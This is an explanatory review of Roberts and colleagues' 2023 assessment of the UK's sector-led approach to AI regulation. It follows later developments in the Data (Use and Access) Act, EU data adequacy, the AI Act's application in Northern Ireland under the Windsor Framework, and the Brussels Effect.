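# Huw Roberts and co-authors on UK AI regulation and Britain's claim to global leadership

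## UK policy on AI from 2016 to the March 2023 White Paper

*Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023), published in Internet Policy Review in May 2023, assessed the British government's plan for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) against the government's own two aims: to build the world's most trusted and pro-innovation system for governing AI, and to lead the international conversation about it. Roberts and colleagues liked the plan's starting point of leaving AI to existing regulators, each within its own remit, instead of passing one AI law. They expected trouble from ministers' wish to encourage innovation by loosening checks, from friction between the UK Parliament and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and from Britain's dependence on decisions in the European Union (EU). They warned that Britain could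 become a "reluctant follower" in AI governance unless later policy dealt with these problems.

### From the Brexit vote to a national strategy

After the 2016 vote to leave the EU, the government identified emerging technology, including AI, as a source of growth. Its Industrial Strategy of November 2017 made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges", and an AI Sector Deal followed in April 2018. Roberts and colleagues put the funding at nearly £1 billion. The UK government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) gives a total of up to £950 million, which included contributions from industry and universities and up to £342 million from existing budgets.

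The government also created new institutions, including an Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a body to advise it on data and AI. By 2021 Britain had released 53 national AI policies, second only to the United States with 55, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Roberts and co-authors cite the count as a sign of keen interest but warn that it is not evidence of better results.

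The UK government first took a national position on regulating AI in June 2018, when it agreed with a House of Lords committee that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that sector regulators were best placed to consider what their sectors might need. The committee also warned that the extra work could heavily burden regulators, and asked ministers to take the National Audit Office's advice on whether regulators had the resources. Ministers answered with a £10 million fund for regulators' new approaches and £9 million for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, but did not mention the audit office in their reply.

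Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) record in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, that the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, shared much of ministers' caution in 2017. The Society thought overarching regulation inappropriate, though particular uses of AI might merit restriction. The EU was more assertive over the same years.

Regulators then moved at very different speeds. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection authority, produced a guide to AI audits, while the equality regulator issued no guidance on AI between 2018 and 2021. In 2020 the ICO, the competition authority and the communications regulator Ofcom set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) to coordinate their work on digital matters, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in April 2021. The usual name for the British approach, "sector-led", is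 only loosely accurate. Roberts and colleagues point out that the ICO and the equality regulator work across the whole economy, so their remits overlap with those of the regulators for health, finance or transport.

The approach also left room for the devolved governments. Scotland published an AI strategy in 2021, six months before the UK government did, aiming to become a leader in "trustworthy AI". It based its ethical approach on OECD and UNICEF principles, but Roberts and his co-authors found little in it on how to govern AI in practice.

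The UK government's own strategy, the *National AI Strategy*, came out on 22 September 2021. It covered ten years and aimed to turn Britain into "a global AI superpower". In it, ministers promised a "most trusted and pro-innovation" system of governance, and Roberts and co-authors later held them to that promise. Ministers also reopened the 2018 question of whether to rely on separate regulators, conceding that this had drawbacks such as contradictory approaches in different sectors and overlapping mandates. According to Ritchie and colleagues, ministers undertook to review two alternatives, removing some existing rules or adding new ones across all sectors, and deferred the decision to a White Paper, a formal statement of what a government intends to do.

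In July 2022, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published a preliminary version of the government's approach, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. In it, ministers criticised existing regulation for unclear law, overlapping remits, gaps and inconsistent powers. For example, the ICO can fine an organisation that breaches data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot fine one that breaches equality law. Ministers proposed a set of common principles without legal force, which each regulator would interpret for its own field. They also declined to copy the EU's relatively fixed definition of AI, which they thought was too coarse and could slow innovation.

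### What the White Paper proposed

The UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the White Paper that Roberts and colleagues assessed, on 29 March 2023. In it, the government kept its 2018 position and added mechanisms for coordination.

The White Paper began by identifying AI by two characteristics that make it difficult to regulate, rather than by a legal definition. An AI system is adaptive when it infers patterns from data instead of following instructions written by a programmer, which makes its results hard to explain. It is autonomous when it can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to assign responsibility. One of the government's examples was an automated healthcare triage system that predicts a patient's condition from patterns in medical records and may recommend a treatment directly to the patient.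 If the advice is wrong, it is unclear who is liable.

The government then chose to regulate uses of AI and not the technology. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot in medical diagnosis. Even in critical infrastructure, a system that spots superficial scratches on machinery is fairly low risk. So the government would assign no rules or risk levels to whole sectors or whole technologies. Regulators would apply five principles, which build on the OECD's, to the uses within their remits:

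- Safety, security and robustness: a system works reliably and securely throughout its life, and those responsible keep assessing its risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people can find out when and why an organisation uses AI and how the system reaches its decisions, in a degree that suits the risk.
- Fairness: a system does not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
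- Accountability and governance: there are clear lines of responsibility, from research and development through to use.
- Contestability and redress: people can challenge a decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

On contestability, the UK government acknowledged that it would create no new rights or routes to redress at this stage. It showed what the principles would mean for a business using a fictional recruitment company, whose software shortlists job applicants and may discriminate against groups that employers have rarely hired. The equality regulator, the ICO and the inspectorate for employment agencies could issue joint guidance on what the company should disclose, how it should look for bias and how applicants could contest a result. The company would follow that guidance under existing laws.

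To keep the regulators consistent, the government proposed central functions, which it would run itself at first and might later hand to an independent body. The summary of the White Paper lists six activities:

- monitoring and evaluating how well the framework works
- assessing AI risks across the economy
- scanning the horizon for new developments and gaps
- supporting testbeds and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products with a regulator's help
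- educating businesses and the public
- keeping British rules compatible with those of other countries

A fuller list in the body of the document adds a seventh central function, helping regulators to apply the principles coherently. Roberts and colleagues also count six, but they include central guidance and coordination and leave out evaluation and education. They introduce all six with a sentence about monitoring cross-cutting risks, which the government wrote only about the risk function. The central functions were also meant to check whether regulators were holding innovation back. The main complaint from Roberts and colleagues is that the government gave little detail on how the functions would be funded or structured.

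Regulators gained no new powers or wider remits. They were to apply the principles with their existing resources, although some had told the UK government that they lacked the legal basis to do so, and its own research had found gaps in AI expertise at many of them. The government planned to introduce a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles later, "when parliamentary time allows". A regulator would then have to show that it had taken the principles into account, but could still decide that its sector needed no action. The government would not legislate at all if monitoring suggested that the voluntary version worked well enough. Roberts and colleagues report the delay and the reason for it, a fear that early legislation would harm innovation, but they do not mention this condition, so the duty sounds firmer in their account than it was.

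Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fitted the scheme badly. The government acknowledged that they were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. It still thought specific rules were premature, but made the models a core focus of its monitoring. It raised the idea of tracking the computing power used to train them, perhaps with a legal requirement to report models above a certain size. It also thought it was too soon to decide how to divide liability between the companies that develop AI and those that use it.

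The EU's draft AI Act, by contrast, was a single law that would place binding requirements on different types of AI system in every sector. China was regulating one application at a time, with separate rules for recommender systems, which choose what a user sees next, and for generative AI.

### Reserved and devolved powers

No single UK legislature has sole responsibility for all the policy areas that AI affects. Westminster keeps some powers, known as "reserved" powers, and since the late 1990s has transferred others, known as "devolved" powers, to the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

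The use of health data in AI falls under both reserved and devolved powers. Data protection is reserved, so the ICO's guidance on AI and personal data applies throughout the UK. Health is devolved, and so, usually, is what the health service calls information governance, which includes the rules on who may use patient data for purposes other than care. A company that wanted to train a diagnostic system on hospital records from Glasgow and Cardiff would therefore have to follow one data protection law and two sets of access rules.

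Roberts and colleagues think this division of powers helps explain why Britain preferred to work through existing regulators. A general AI law on the EU's model would have to rest on reserved powers such as data protection, or win the consent of the devolved administrations. Otherwise Westminster would have to break the Sewel Convention, under which it does not normally legislate on devolved matters without consent. The government avoided the choice in the White Paper by proposing no new law. In the two paragraphs it gave to devolution, it said the framework would cover the whole UK and work through reserved statutes such as the Data Protection Act 2018 and the Equality Act 2010. Ministers would consult the devolved administrations on the central functions and on any future duty.

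### The paper's two tests

Roberts and colleagues test the British approach against two aims from government documents. They ask whether it would establish the "most trusted and pro-innovation system of governance", a goal from the National AI Strategy, and whether it would help the UK to "lead the international conversation on AI governance", a phrase from the White Paper. They call this language nationalistic and competitive, and common in national AI policies, but they see reasonable aspirations behind it and restate each slogan as something an analyst can assess.

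Roberts and his co-authors treat the promise of trust as a question of ethics, asking whether the approach promotes AI that preserves fundamental rights and limits harm to individuals and society. They treat leadership as a question of influence, and ask whether the approach strengthens the UK's standing abroad, for instance through new schemes that other governments copy. They infer from policy documents that ministers wanted this influence because it would help to attract AI companies and bring international rules closer to British values.

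The restatement is harder to test because it replaces public trust, which a poll can measure, with a judgement about whether a system is ethically permissible. Roberts and co-authors set no threshold for that judgement, and they give no criterion for innovation. They take the promotion of AI as given, because the government did, and set aside cases where it might be best not to use AI at all. Leadership is easier to check, because one can see whether another country has adopted a British idea. The government had assumed that Britain already led when it wrote that the country must act quickly "to continue to lead". Roberts and co-authors improved on this by treating Britain's leadership as an open question.

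### Method, dates and the authors' ties

In this contextual policy analysis, Roberts and co-authors interpret the government's documents in light of the surrounding law, domestic politics and diplomacy, using published research and news reports. They collected no new data, whether by interviewing, surveying or measuring outcomes. They forecast where British policy was heading from a handful of cases.

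The journal received the manuscript on 11 December 2022, accepted it on 2 March 2023 and published it on 26 May. The White Paper appeared 27 days after acceptance, so the passages about it were presumably added later. Two details support this inference. The reference list includes an ICO post of 3 April 2023, and the paper calls one of the two characteristics of AI "adaptiveness", the term used in the July 2022 policy paper, where the White Paper has "adaptivity". Conventus Law's summary of the policy paper, *UK Government paper on its proposed approach to regulating AI*, confirms the earlier term. Most likely, the version the journal accepted was an argument about the 2022 proposals, which Roberts and his co-authors then updated to cover the White Paper.

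The article discloses that four of its six authors had ties to bodies it discusses. Huw Roberts, Christopher Thomas and Alexander Babuta had worked at the CDEI, and Luciano Floridi had sat on its advisory board. Roberts had also been a contractor for the DRCF. Of the other two, Jessica Morley lists no ties, and Mariarosaria Taddeo discloses only a non-executive post at a company, Noovle. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Huw Roberts* page, Roberts had also helped to develop the National AI Strategy while working for the government, which the article's acknowledgements do not mention. He was therefore testing British policy against a promise in a document he had worked on. The authors declared that no competing interests had influenced the text. Their background gave them inside knowledge of the CDEI and the DRCF, but it is also a reason to treat their proposals to give both bodies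 a larger role with some care.

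## The paper's case for and against the British approach at home

### The advantages of many regulators

Roberts and colleagues agree with the government that AI's risks depend on how it is used. They add that AI covers different techniques, so a general rule can be too strict for one use and too loose for another.

In *How the UK is getting AI regulation right*, a defence of the 2023 White Paper, the legal scholar Asress Gikay gives an example of evidence taken out of context. Some American internet companies used software to guess a person's sex from a photograph, and it did badly on darker-skinned women. Opponents of police facial recognition in Britain cited that result, although the police use a different kind of system, which compares faces with a watch list under stricter legal rules. An error rate from one task proves little about the other, but Gikay gives no test results to show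 that the police systems work well.

The British approach is also faster, because a regulator can rewrite its guidance without waiting for parliamentary time. In 2022, for example, the College of Policing told forces in England and Wales how to use live facial recognition in line with existing data protection and human rights law. Roberts and colleagues contrast this with the EU, where policymakers had to revise the draft AI Act to account for large language models before it had passed. They go too far in saying that such revisions will be impossible afterwards, since a legislature can amend its own laws. They concede that guidance protects people only as well as the legislation it is based on, so their argument for flexibility depends on Britain keeping that legislation strong.

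Roberts and co-authors also expect many regulators to produce more new ideas than a single one would, because each draws on its own expertise. Their examples include the medicines regulator's work on medical apps and the competition authority's work on third-party cookies. These show that regulators were active, but neither is specifically about AI.

In a footnote, Roberts and his co-authors answer the possible objection that a dedicated AI regulator would be better placed to invent rules for AI. They argue that an existing body such as the ICO would bring only one regulatory tradition to the job, that a new body would lack knowledge of neighbouring policy areas, and that concentrating responsibility in one place would leave a narrower set of powers to experiment with. These arguments all concern who would produce the most novel ideas. They leave open who would enforce the rules best and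 who would deal with uses of AI that no existing regulator supervises.

Gikay adds a better reason for spreading the work among several regulators, which is that a single regulator that performed badly would affect AI everywhere. But Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, points to an inconsistency in the government's position. Ministers rejected a new regulator because it would cause "complexity and confusion" among existing ones, yet their whole plan relied on regulators coordinating with each other. Gikay also recognises that coordination is a problem, since a maker of self-driving cars could get contradictory guidance from the regulators for transport, insurance and data protection. He proposes compelling regulators to consult the central body and letting them issue fines once they have enforcement powers, so the system he defends is rather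 stronger than the one in the White Paper.

### Assurance and sandboxes

Roberts and colleagues think Britain was pioneering in two areas. One is AI assurance, which means checking whether a system is ethical, complies with the law or works as its maker claims. An auditor might test a recruitment tool for bias, for instance, and a certificate could eventually show buyers that it had passed. In a 2021 roadmap, the CDEI set out a five-year plan for a market in such services, supplied by established professional firms and start-ups. These services would help regulators monitor compliance and give customers a reason to trust the product. The DRCF followed in 2022 with a report on auditing algorithms, and the government funded an AI Standards Hub, led by the Alan Turing Institute, to help develop the technical standards auditors would need.

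A company can use an audit to look responsible without changing much, a practice known as "ethics washing". The risk is serious when the company pays the auditor and no shared standard sets out what to check. Roberts and his co-authors acknowledge that shared rules were still lacking, but they prefer the British plan to the EU's draft law, in which lawmakers required assessments but gave less thought to where the auditors would come from.

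The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, also supports assurance in its July 2023 report *Regulating AI in the UK*. But in a shorter briefing published with the report, it warns that assurance could become a "point of failure" if policymakers expect too much of a young market. Sanchez-Graells is harsher and thinks ministers were using assurance and standards to avoid deciding who is accountable when AI causes harm.

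The other area is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial that often uses real data. The Financial Conduct Authority launched the first for financial technology in 2015. The ICO later opened one where any organisation covered by data protection law can test a product and get advice on whether it is legal. In the White Paper, the government promised a sandbox for AI that several regulators would run together.

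As evidence of success, Roberts and colleagues cite positive feedback from participants and the spread of sandboxes to other countries, including their place in the EU's draft AI Act. The spread is good evidence of British influence, which was one of their two tests. Neither fact shows that products from a sandbox are safer than others, and companies have an obvious reason to give positive feedback because they receive free legal advice.

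Sanchez-Graells doubts the joint sandbox would work. Regulators with conflicting duties would have to agree on each product, and their staff might know less than the companies they supervised. A single AI authority could instead run the sandbox and call in a sector regulator when a project needed one. The Ada Lovelace Institute noticed that the government planned sandboxes and an advice service for businesses, but nothing similar for people who wanted to complain about harm from AI.

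### Too few experts, and sectors without a regulator

The decentralised approach needs expertise at many regulators at once, and they have to compete for it with companies that pay better. The government commissioned the Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, published in 2022, to find out how prepared regulators were. Its researchers interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and found "significant readiness gaps". Many regulators were at an early stage, short of skills and money, and not coordinating enough. The researchers recommended a shared hub, run by a politically independent institution with recognised expertise in AI.

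That description fits the Alan Turing Institute, where two of the paper's authors worked. The finding is still credible because the regulators' own staff admitted the gaps. Roberts and colleagues thought the White Paper's central functions could help if the government funded them properly.

Giving regulators more staff would not help in areas that have no regulator. These gaps are the Ada Lovelace Institute's main criticism, and Roberts and his co-authors say much less about them. The institute found that "large swathes" of the economy were unregulated or only partly regulated. No regulator fully oversees recruitment and employment. Oversight of policing and education is patchy, and central government departments often have no direct regulator when they administer benefits or look for tax fraud. It was unclear who would apply the White Paper's five principles in any of these areas.

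To see what this would mean in practice, the institute asked the law firm AWO to analyse three imagined cases:

| Use of AI | Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Could the person get redress? |
|---|---|---|
| Managing shifts at work | Unlikely: the ICO and the equality regulator lack information and resources | Impractical: data protection breaches require a civil claim |
| Assessing mortgage applicants from biometric data | Moderate chance: the Financial Conduct Authority has strong powers | Practical: there is a free ombudsman |
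| Advising benefits claimants through a government chatbot | Very unlikely: only the ICO could act | AWO rated the legal safeguards on the use of the tool as low |

The sector-led approach does fairly well in the mortgage case, where a strong sector regulator exists, although the applicant would struggle to discover the harm. It does badly in the employment and benefits cases, which lacked a dedicated regulator. AWO based its exact ratings on the assumption that Parliament would pass the data protection bill then before it, which never happened, but the bill was not the reason those two areas lacked a regulator.

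### Three cases of deregulation

Roberts and colleagues doubted that ministers would fill such gaps, because ministers had been weakening the powers and independence of oversight bodies since Brexit. The paper gave three examples.

The draft Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have given ministers the power to approve codes of practice from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and would have required the ICO to consider growth and innovation alongside data protection. Roberts and his co-authors feared that ministers could use these changes together to block an AI policy for not being "pro-innovation" enough. Most respondents to the government's consultation had opposed both changes. Thirty civil society organisations said the consultation was unlawful because the government had not consulted the groups that the changes would affect most.

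The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, disagreed. In the ICO's *Information Commissioner's Response to the Data Protection and Digital Information (No 2)* (2023), dated four days after the paper appeared, he said that ministers had addressed earlier concerns and that the bill now kept the regulator independent. According to Local Government Lawyer, Edwards and his predecessor, Elizabeth Denham, had both opposed an earlier plan for ministers to approve all significant guidance. The bill left ministers a "limited power" over statutory codes and gave Parliament the final say. Roberts and colleagues had cited the 2022 version of the bill, which the government replaced in March 2023. They also described codes and statutory guidance as the ICO's main tools for governing AI, although its existing guidance on AI was not a statutory code. One witness to the Commons committee on the bill, in Parallel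 Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2023), found the commissioner's confidence "surprising".

The bill fell when Parliament dissolved before the 2024 election. The new Labour government introduced a successor, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. According to the UK Government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025), an expert panel now considers each draft code, the ICO publishes an impact assessment, and Parliament approves the result. The Act omits section 124D of the old bill, the ministerial approval power that worried Roberts and colleagues. Ministers also dropped a plan to set strategic priorities for the ICO, a decision Edwards welcomed in the *Information Commissioner's response to the Data (Use and Access) (DUA) Bill*.

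The government dropped the more dangerous of the two proposals and kept the milder one, the innovation duty. The regulator must consider the desirability of promoting innovation and competition, but this ranks below its principal objective of protecting personal data and promoting public trust. In its *DUA Bill* briefing, the Open Rights Group, a campaign group, still supported an amendment to remove the duty, arguing that it sets innovation against enforcement.

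Roberts and his co-authors do not discuss the part of the bill with the most direct effect on AI. As the Ada Lovelace Institute explained, data protection law largely prohibited organisations from making significant decisions about people by automated means alone. Under the bill, most such decisions would become legal if the organisation had safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. The 2025 Act made the same change, keeping the general prohibition only for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Edwards thought this struck a good balance. All the Act's data protection provisions were in force by 19 June 2026, according to the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025, since updated).

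The second case is the CDEI, an advisory body. The government originally promised to give it a statutory footing and to respond publicly to its recommendations. From 2021 official documents described it as a partner that helps organisations use data and AI responsibly, and the promise of statutory independence disappeared. Roberts and colleagues, several of whom knew the CDEI from the inside, argue that a body that depends on government departments wanting its help has little incentive to tell them anything unwelcome. This is plausible, but they give no example of advice that the CDEI softened or withheld. Of the three cases, later events supported them most clearly in this one. In February 2024 the government renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and kept it inside the science department, without statutory independence.

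The third case is the Digital Markets Unit, which the government set up within the competition authority in 2021 to stop the largest technology companies from abusing their position. Two years later it still had no legal powers to set rules for these companies, while the EU's equivalent law had come into force in 2022. Several senior politicians had spoken against intervention. Roberts and colleagues took this as a sign that any regulator would find it hard to get new powers over AI.

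Ministers introduced the necessary bill on 25 April 2023, a month before the paper appeared, although the paper mentions only an intention to legislate. The bill became the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act in May 2024, and the new powers took effect in January 2025. That October, the competition authority used them to designate Google's search business, and then Apple's and Google's mobile platforms, for special rules. The government was slow to strengthen the regulator, but it eventually did, so this case is no longer evidence of general deregulation.

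### Whether deregulation helps innovation

Roberts and colleagues argue that the government was wrong to assume lighter rules would encourage companies to innovate. They expect weak checks to lead to more scandals, which will reduce public trust in AI, already lower in Britain than in other large AI markets. They predict that people and campaign groups will then sue organisations under data protection and equality law. They also expect changes to the law to leave companies unsure what is legal and hesitant to build or use AI, especially in higher-risk areas, reducing innovation.

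Much of the legal uncertainty was supposed to come from a plan to let around 4,000 EU-derived laws lapse at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to keep them. On 10 May 2023, 16 days before the paper came out, the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, replaced the automatic expiry with a list of about 600 laws to revoke. Parliament passed this narrower version in June. Roberts and his co-authors still present the larger figure as current.

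The evidence for the other steps is thin. Roberts and his co-authors support their claim that the government's assumption is false with a five-page 2016 article, "What is data ethics?", by Floridi and Taddeo, two of the co-authors. They do not compare investment or adoption in countries with stricter and looser rules, or name a British scandal that made companies abandon AI. The argument is also in tension with itself, because if the government weakened data protection law, people would have fewer grounds to sue.

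Other research gives some support to the link between regulation and trust. In a national survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 62% of people said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and 59% wanted a clear way to appeal to a human. However, people who feel more comfortable with AI won't necessarily use or buy more of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute also argued that Britain's fragmented rules already raised costs for businesses and discouraged them from adopting AI. The Alan Turing Institute listed public trust, certainty about what regulators expect, and no undue regulatory obstacles as conditions for adoption, the last of which is the government's point.

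Roberts and colleagues assert that British deregulation as a whole would reduce innovation, but they do not show it. The evidence supports the weaker claim that removing rules does not automatically produce innovation, and that removing the ones people trust could backfire.

Their ethical objection is stronger. If regulators lack money and powers, companies will have too much influence over the rules they help to write, and companies have not policed themselves reliably. Google and Microsoft had recently dismissed AI ethics staff.

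### General-purpose AI

A sector-led system works better for AI products with one main use than for general-purpose AI, which has many. Roberts and colleagues give the example of an image recognition system that can find both potholes and signs of skin cancer. The highways authority and the medicines regulator can each examine the use in their own sector, but neither is responsible for the underlying system. The problem is bigger with large language models, because one model may be used in products in almost every sector.

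Some risks also arise before any sector is involved. Training a large model is so expensive that a few companies could dominate the market. Other risks, such as false information and help with cyberattacks, spread across many sectors at once. Regulators might interpret the White Paper's principles differently for the same model, and a company could then look for the most lenient regulator. Roberts and his co-authors thought that even a well-funded central team would find it hard to coordinate the response to these problems.

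The Ada Lovelace Institute explained the mechanism more fully. Many regulators can examine a technology only when someone sells or uses it. Developers make the important decisions earlier, when they choose the training data and test the model. If regulators cannot reach the developer, responsibility tends to fall on the business that uses the model, which may be unable to fix the model. The institute thought this would be especially bad for Britain, whose AI companies mostly build services on other companies' models.

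Existing regulators could do something about foundation models. The Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence* explainer notes that the competition authority published an initial report on them in September 2023. But its remit covers competition and consumer protection, and a model that helps someone write malicious software raises neither issue directly. This gap is the strongest part of the domestic case against the White Paper, because it would remain even if ministers were not hostile to regulation and sector regulators were well funded.

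### Devolution

Roberts and colleagues also thought that the approach could fragment between the nations of the UK. Their main evidence is a dispute unrelated to AI. In January 2023 the UK government blocked a Scottish bill that would have made it easier for people to change their legal gender. Gender recognition is devolved, but UK ministers argued that the bill would affect equality law, which is largely reserved to Westminster. They blocked it under section 35 of the Scotland Act 1998, a veto that no government had used before.

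AI could produce the same kind of conflict because it touches health and education, which are devolved, as well as data protection and equality, which are largely reserved to Westminster. Suppose the Scottish Parliament set strict rules for AI in hospitals, including a test for discrimination. Westminster could say that the test intruded on equality law and block the whole bill. A quieter conflict could arise between the White Paper's central functions and a devolved regulator over how to apply the principles. The two governments already had different priorities. Scotland talked about being an "ethical digital nation", while ministers in London talked about innovation.

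Under the Internal Market Act 2020's principle of mutual recognition, a product that is legal to sell in one part of the UK should be able to be sold in the others, so a stricter Scottish rule might do little to keep out AI products from England. Roberts and his co-authors note that the Act had already damaged relations between Westminster and the devolved governments.

Roberts and co-authors do not cite an actual dispute over AI, so this remains a prediction by analogy. The analogy got stronger in December 2023, when Scotland's Court of Session ruled that London ministers' first use of the veto was lawful and the Scottish government decided not to appeal.

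## The limits the paper saw on British leadership abroad

The paper's standard for leadership was a new British way of governing AI that other countries copy, and regulatory sandboxes had already met it. In their conclusion, Roberts and colleagues wrote of Britain "sharing the leadership role" with other governments. Britain's part would be to find solutions quickly where other countries' laws were too rigid. For example, British experts could help write an international technical standard on auditing AI systems. European standards bodies could then adopt parts of it for the AI Act, and companies across the EU would follow a British idea even though Britain no longer had a vote on EU law.

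To lead in this way, a country needs enough freedom to do things differently, as well as governments and customers abroad who want the result. Roberts and his co-authors thought Britain might not have enough of either.

### Data adequacy

Personal data can flow freely from the EU to another country once the European Commission finds that the country protects it well enough, a status known as data adequacy. In 2021 the Commission adopted two adequacy decisions for the UK, one under the EU's general data protection law and one for law enforcement. For the first time, it added a sunset clause, so the decisions would lapse after four years unless it renewed them. British ministers had repeatedly said they wanted to keep the data flowing. Roberts and colleagues concluded that ministers could not go very far with data protection reform to create distinctive British rules for AI.

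The deadline came as Britain was changing its law. According to EUbusiness' *EU renews free personal data flow with UK*, the European Commission extended the decisions by six months in June 2025 to assess the effects of the Data (Use and Access) Act. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted its opinion on 16 October, as eucrim's *Commission Renewed Adequacy Decisions for Data Transfers to the UK* notes. On 19 December the Commission renewed both decisions until 27 December 2031. It described British safeguards as "essentially equivalent" to the EU's in its announcement, *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025).

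Roberts and colleagues described the test as requiring "the same level" of protection, which sounds stricter than essential equivalence. In practice ministers had some room, since Britain kept its status even after they relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions and gave the ICO a duty to consider innovation. UEA Law School reads the renewal as a judgement that continuity and trust matter more than short-term divergence.

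The limit applied, but less strictly than the paper suggested. It may also have discouraged bolder reforms, such as the ministerial power over ICO codes that the government dropped, though the change of government in 2024 could explain that decision equally well.

### Northern Ireland and the AI Act

To avoid a hard border on the island of Ireland, the UK and the EU agreed after Brexit that Northern Ireland would stay in the UK's customs territory but keep following EU product rules. They revised the arrangement in 2023 and renamed it the Windsor Framework. An annex lists the EU laws that apply in Northern Ireland. Because the AI Act treats many AI systems as products, Roberts and colleagues asked whether it would apply there too, and saw two possible legal readings.

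On one reading, the AI Act would revise product laws already in the annex, so it would apply automatically unless Northern Irish politicians used the Stormont Brake to stop it. On the other reading, it was a new law within the Framework's scope, so it would apply only if the UK and the EU agreed to add it at their Joint Committee, which oversees the Brexit withdrawal agreement.

Roberts and his co-authors describe the brake as a vote by at least 30 of the 90 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly. The rules are stricter, as the Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee's *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains. The 30 members must come from at least two parties, and they can only ask the UK government to act. The government must then be satisfied that the revised law differs significantly from the old one and would have a significant, lasting impact on everyday life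 in Northern Ireland. If so, it notifies the EU within two months of the law's publication, and the old version stays in force.

For a wholly new law, the Assembly can pass an "applicability motion", which needs support from both unionists and nationalists. Without that motion, the UK government must refuse to add the law unless there are exceptional circumstances or the law would not create a new regulatory border between Northern Ireland and Great Britain.

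Both readings turned out to be partly right. The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2024) divided the AI Act between the two routes, as did the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). In the Commission's view, six articles of the Act already applied in Northern Ireland because they amended laws in the annex. The Commission wanted the Joint Committee to add nearly all the remaining provisions, but only as far as they affected the sale and free movement of products.

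The talks took more than a year. According to the UK Government's *Joint Statement following the meeting of the Specialised Committee* (2026), officials finished exchanging views in May 2026, but Britain had still not decided in August. The Joint Committee added the Act to the annex on 10 November 2026, in the Cabinet Office's *Decision No 3/2026 of the Joint Committee* (2026).

To see what this means for a product, imagine an industrial saw made in Birmingham. It has a camera and an AI system that stops the blade when a hand comes too close. The Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from the Northern Irish government, includes a UK government memorandum with the two conditions that make such a machine high-risk under EU law:

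- The AI is a safety component, which means that it prevents harm or that its failure could endanger people or property.
- The machine is of a type that EU law already subjects to an outside safety assessment, even if the manufacturer can avoid the assessment by following an official standard.

If the saw meets both conditions, the original AI Act would have applied its high-risk requirements directly. (The saw would not be high-risk if the AI only adjusted the motor to save electricity.) In July 2026 the EU changed this with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that simplified parts of the Act and delayed others. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply from 2 August 2028. They will cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

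The Framework's annex covers the Machinery Regulation, so these requirements will apply in Northern Ireland from 20 January 2027 whether or not the AI Act does. For machinery, the legal question that Roberts and colleagues raised was already moot when the Joint Committee answered it.

From August 2028, a saw built without regard to the EU's AI requirements could therefore be lawful in England but not in Belfast, which is the outcome the paper described as hypothetical. The manufacturer could sell a saw that meets those requirements throughout the UK, because Britain still accepts the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product complies with EU rules.

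The brake would not have helped much. The Cabinet Office (2026) told the Assembly's scrutiny committee that even if the machinery change did not apply in Northern Ireland, manufacturers there would still have to meet EU requirements to sell in the EU, and would probably struggle to get outside assessors to approve a CE mark without meeting them. The committee concluded in August 2026 that the change met neither of the brake's conditions. Its public survey on the change got no replies, and its consultation got only an email from the ICO.

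This limit proved legally binding, much as the paper expected, but its practical effect is small so far. The UK government thinks relatively few machines would currently count as high-risk. In Irish Legal News' *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK*, the AI lawyer Barry Scannell warned of stricter rules for Northern Irish businesses but called the Commission's 2025 proposal "more symbolic than strictly necessary" in commercial terms.

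### The Brussels Effect

In the rest of the UK, companies may follow EU rules without being legally required to. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels Effect, and it has two steps. A company that needs the EU market finds it easier to follow the EU's rules everywhere than to run several versions of its product. It then presses other governments to adopt similar rules so that it has no extra requirements to meet. Many multinationals applied the EU's data protection law worldwide, for instance, and several governments later copied its main provisions.

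Roberts and colleagues expected the effect to depend on the type of AI:

| Type of AI | Would companies follow EU rules in Britain? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems on international platforms | Likely | Meeting several sets of rules is technically difficult and expensive |
| AI built into products | Probably | Global manufacturers can add the AI requirements to their existing safety checks |
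| Systems with light duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Less likely | Companies that already adapt a service to each country can leave the notice out |
| Minimal-risk systems | No | The EU has only voluntary codes of conduct for them |

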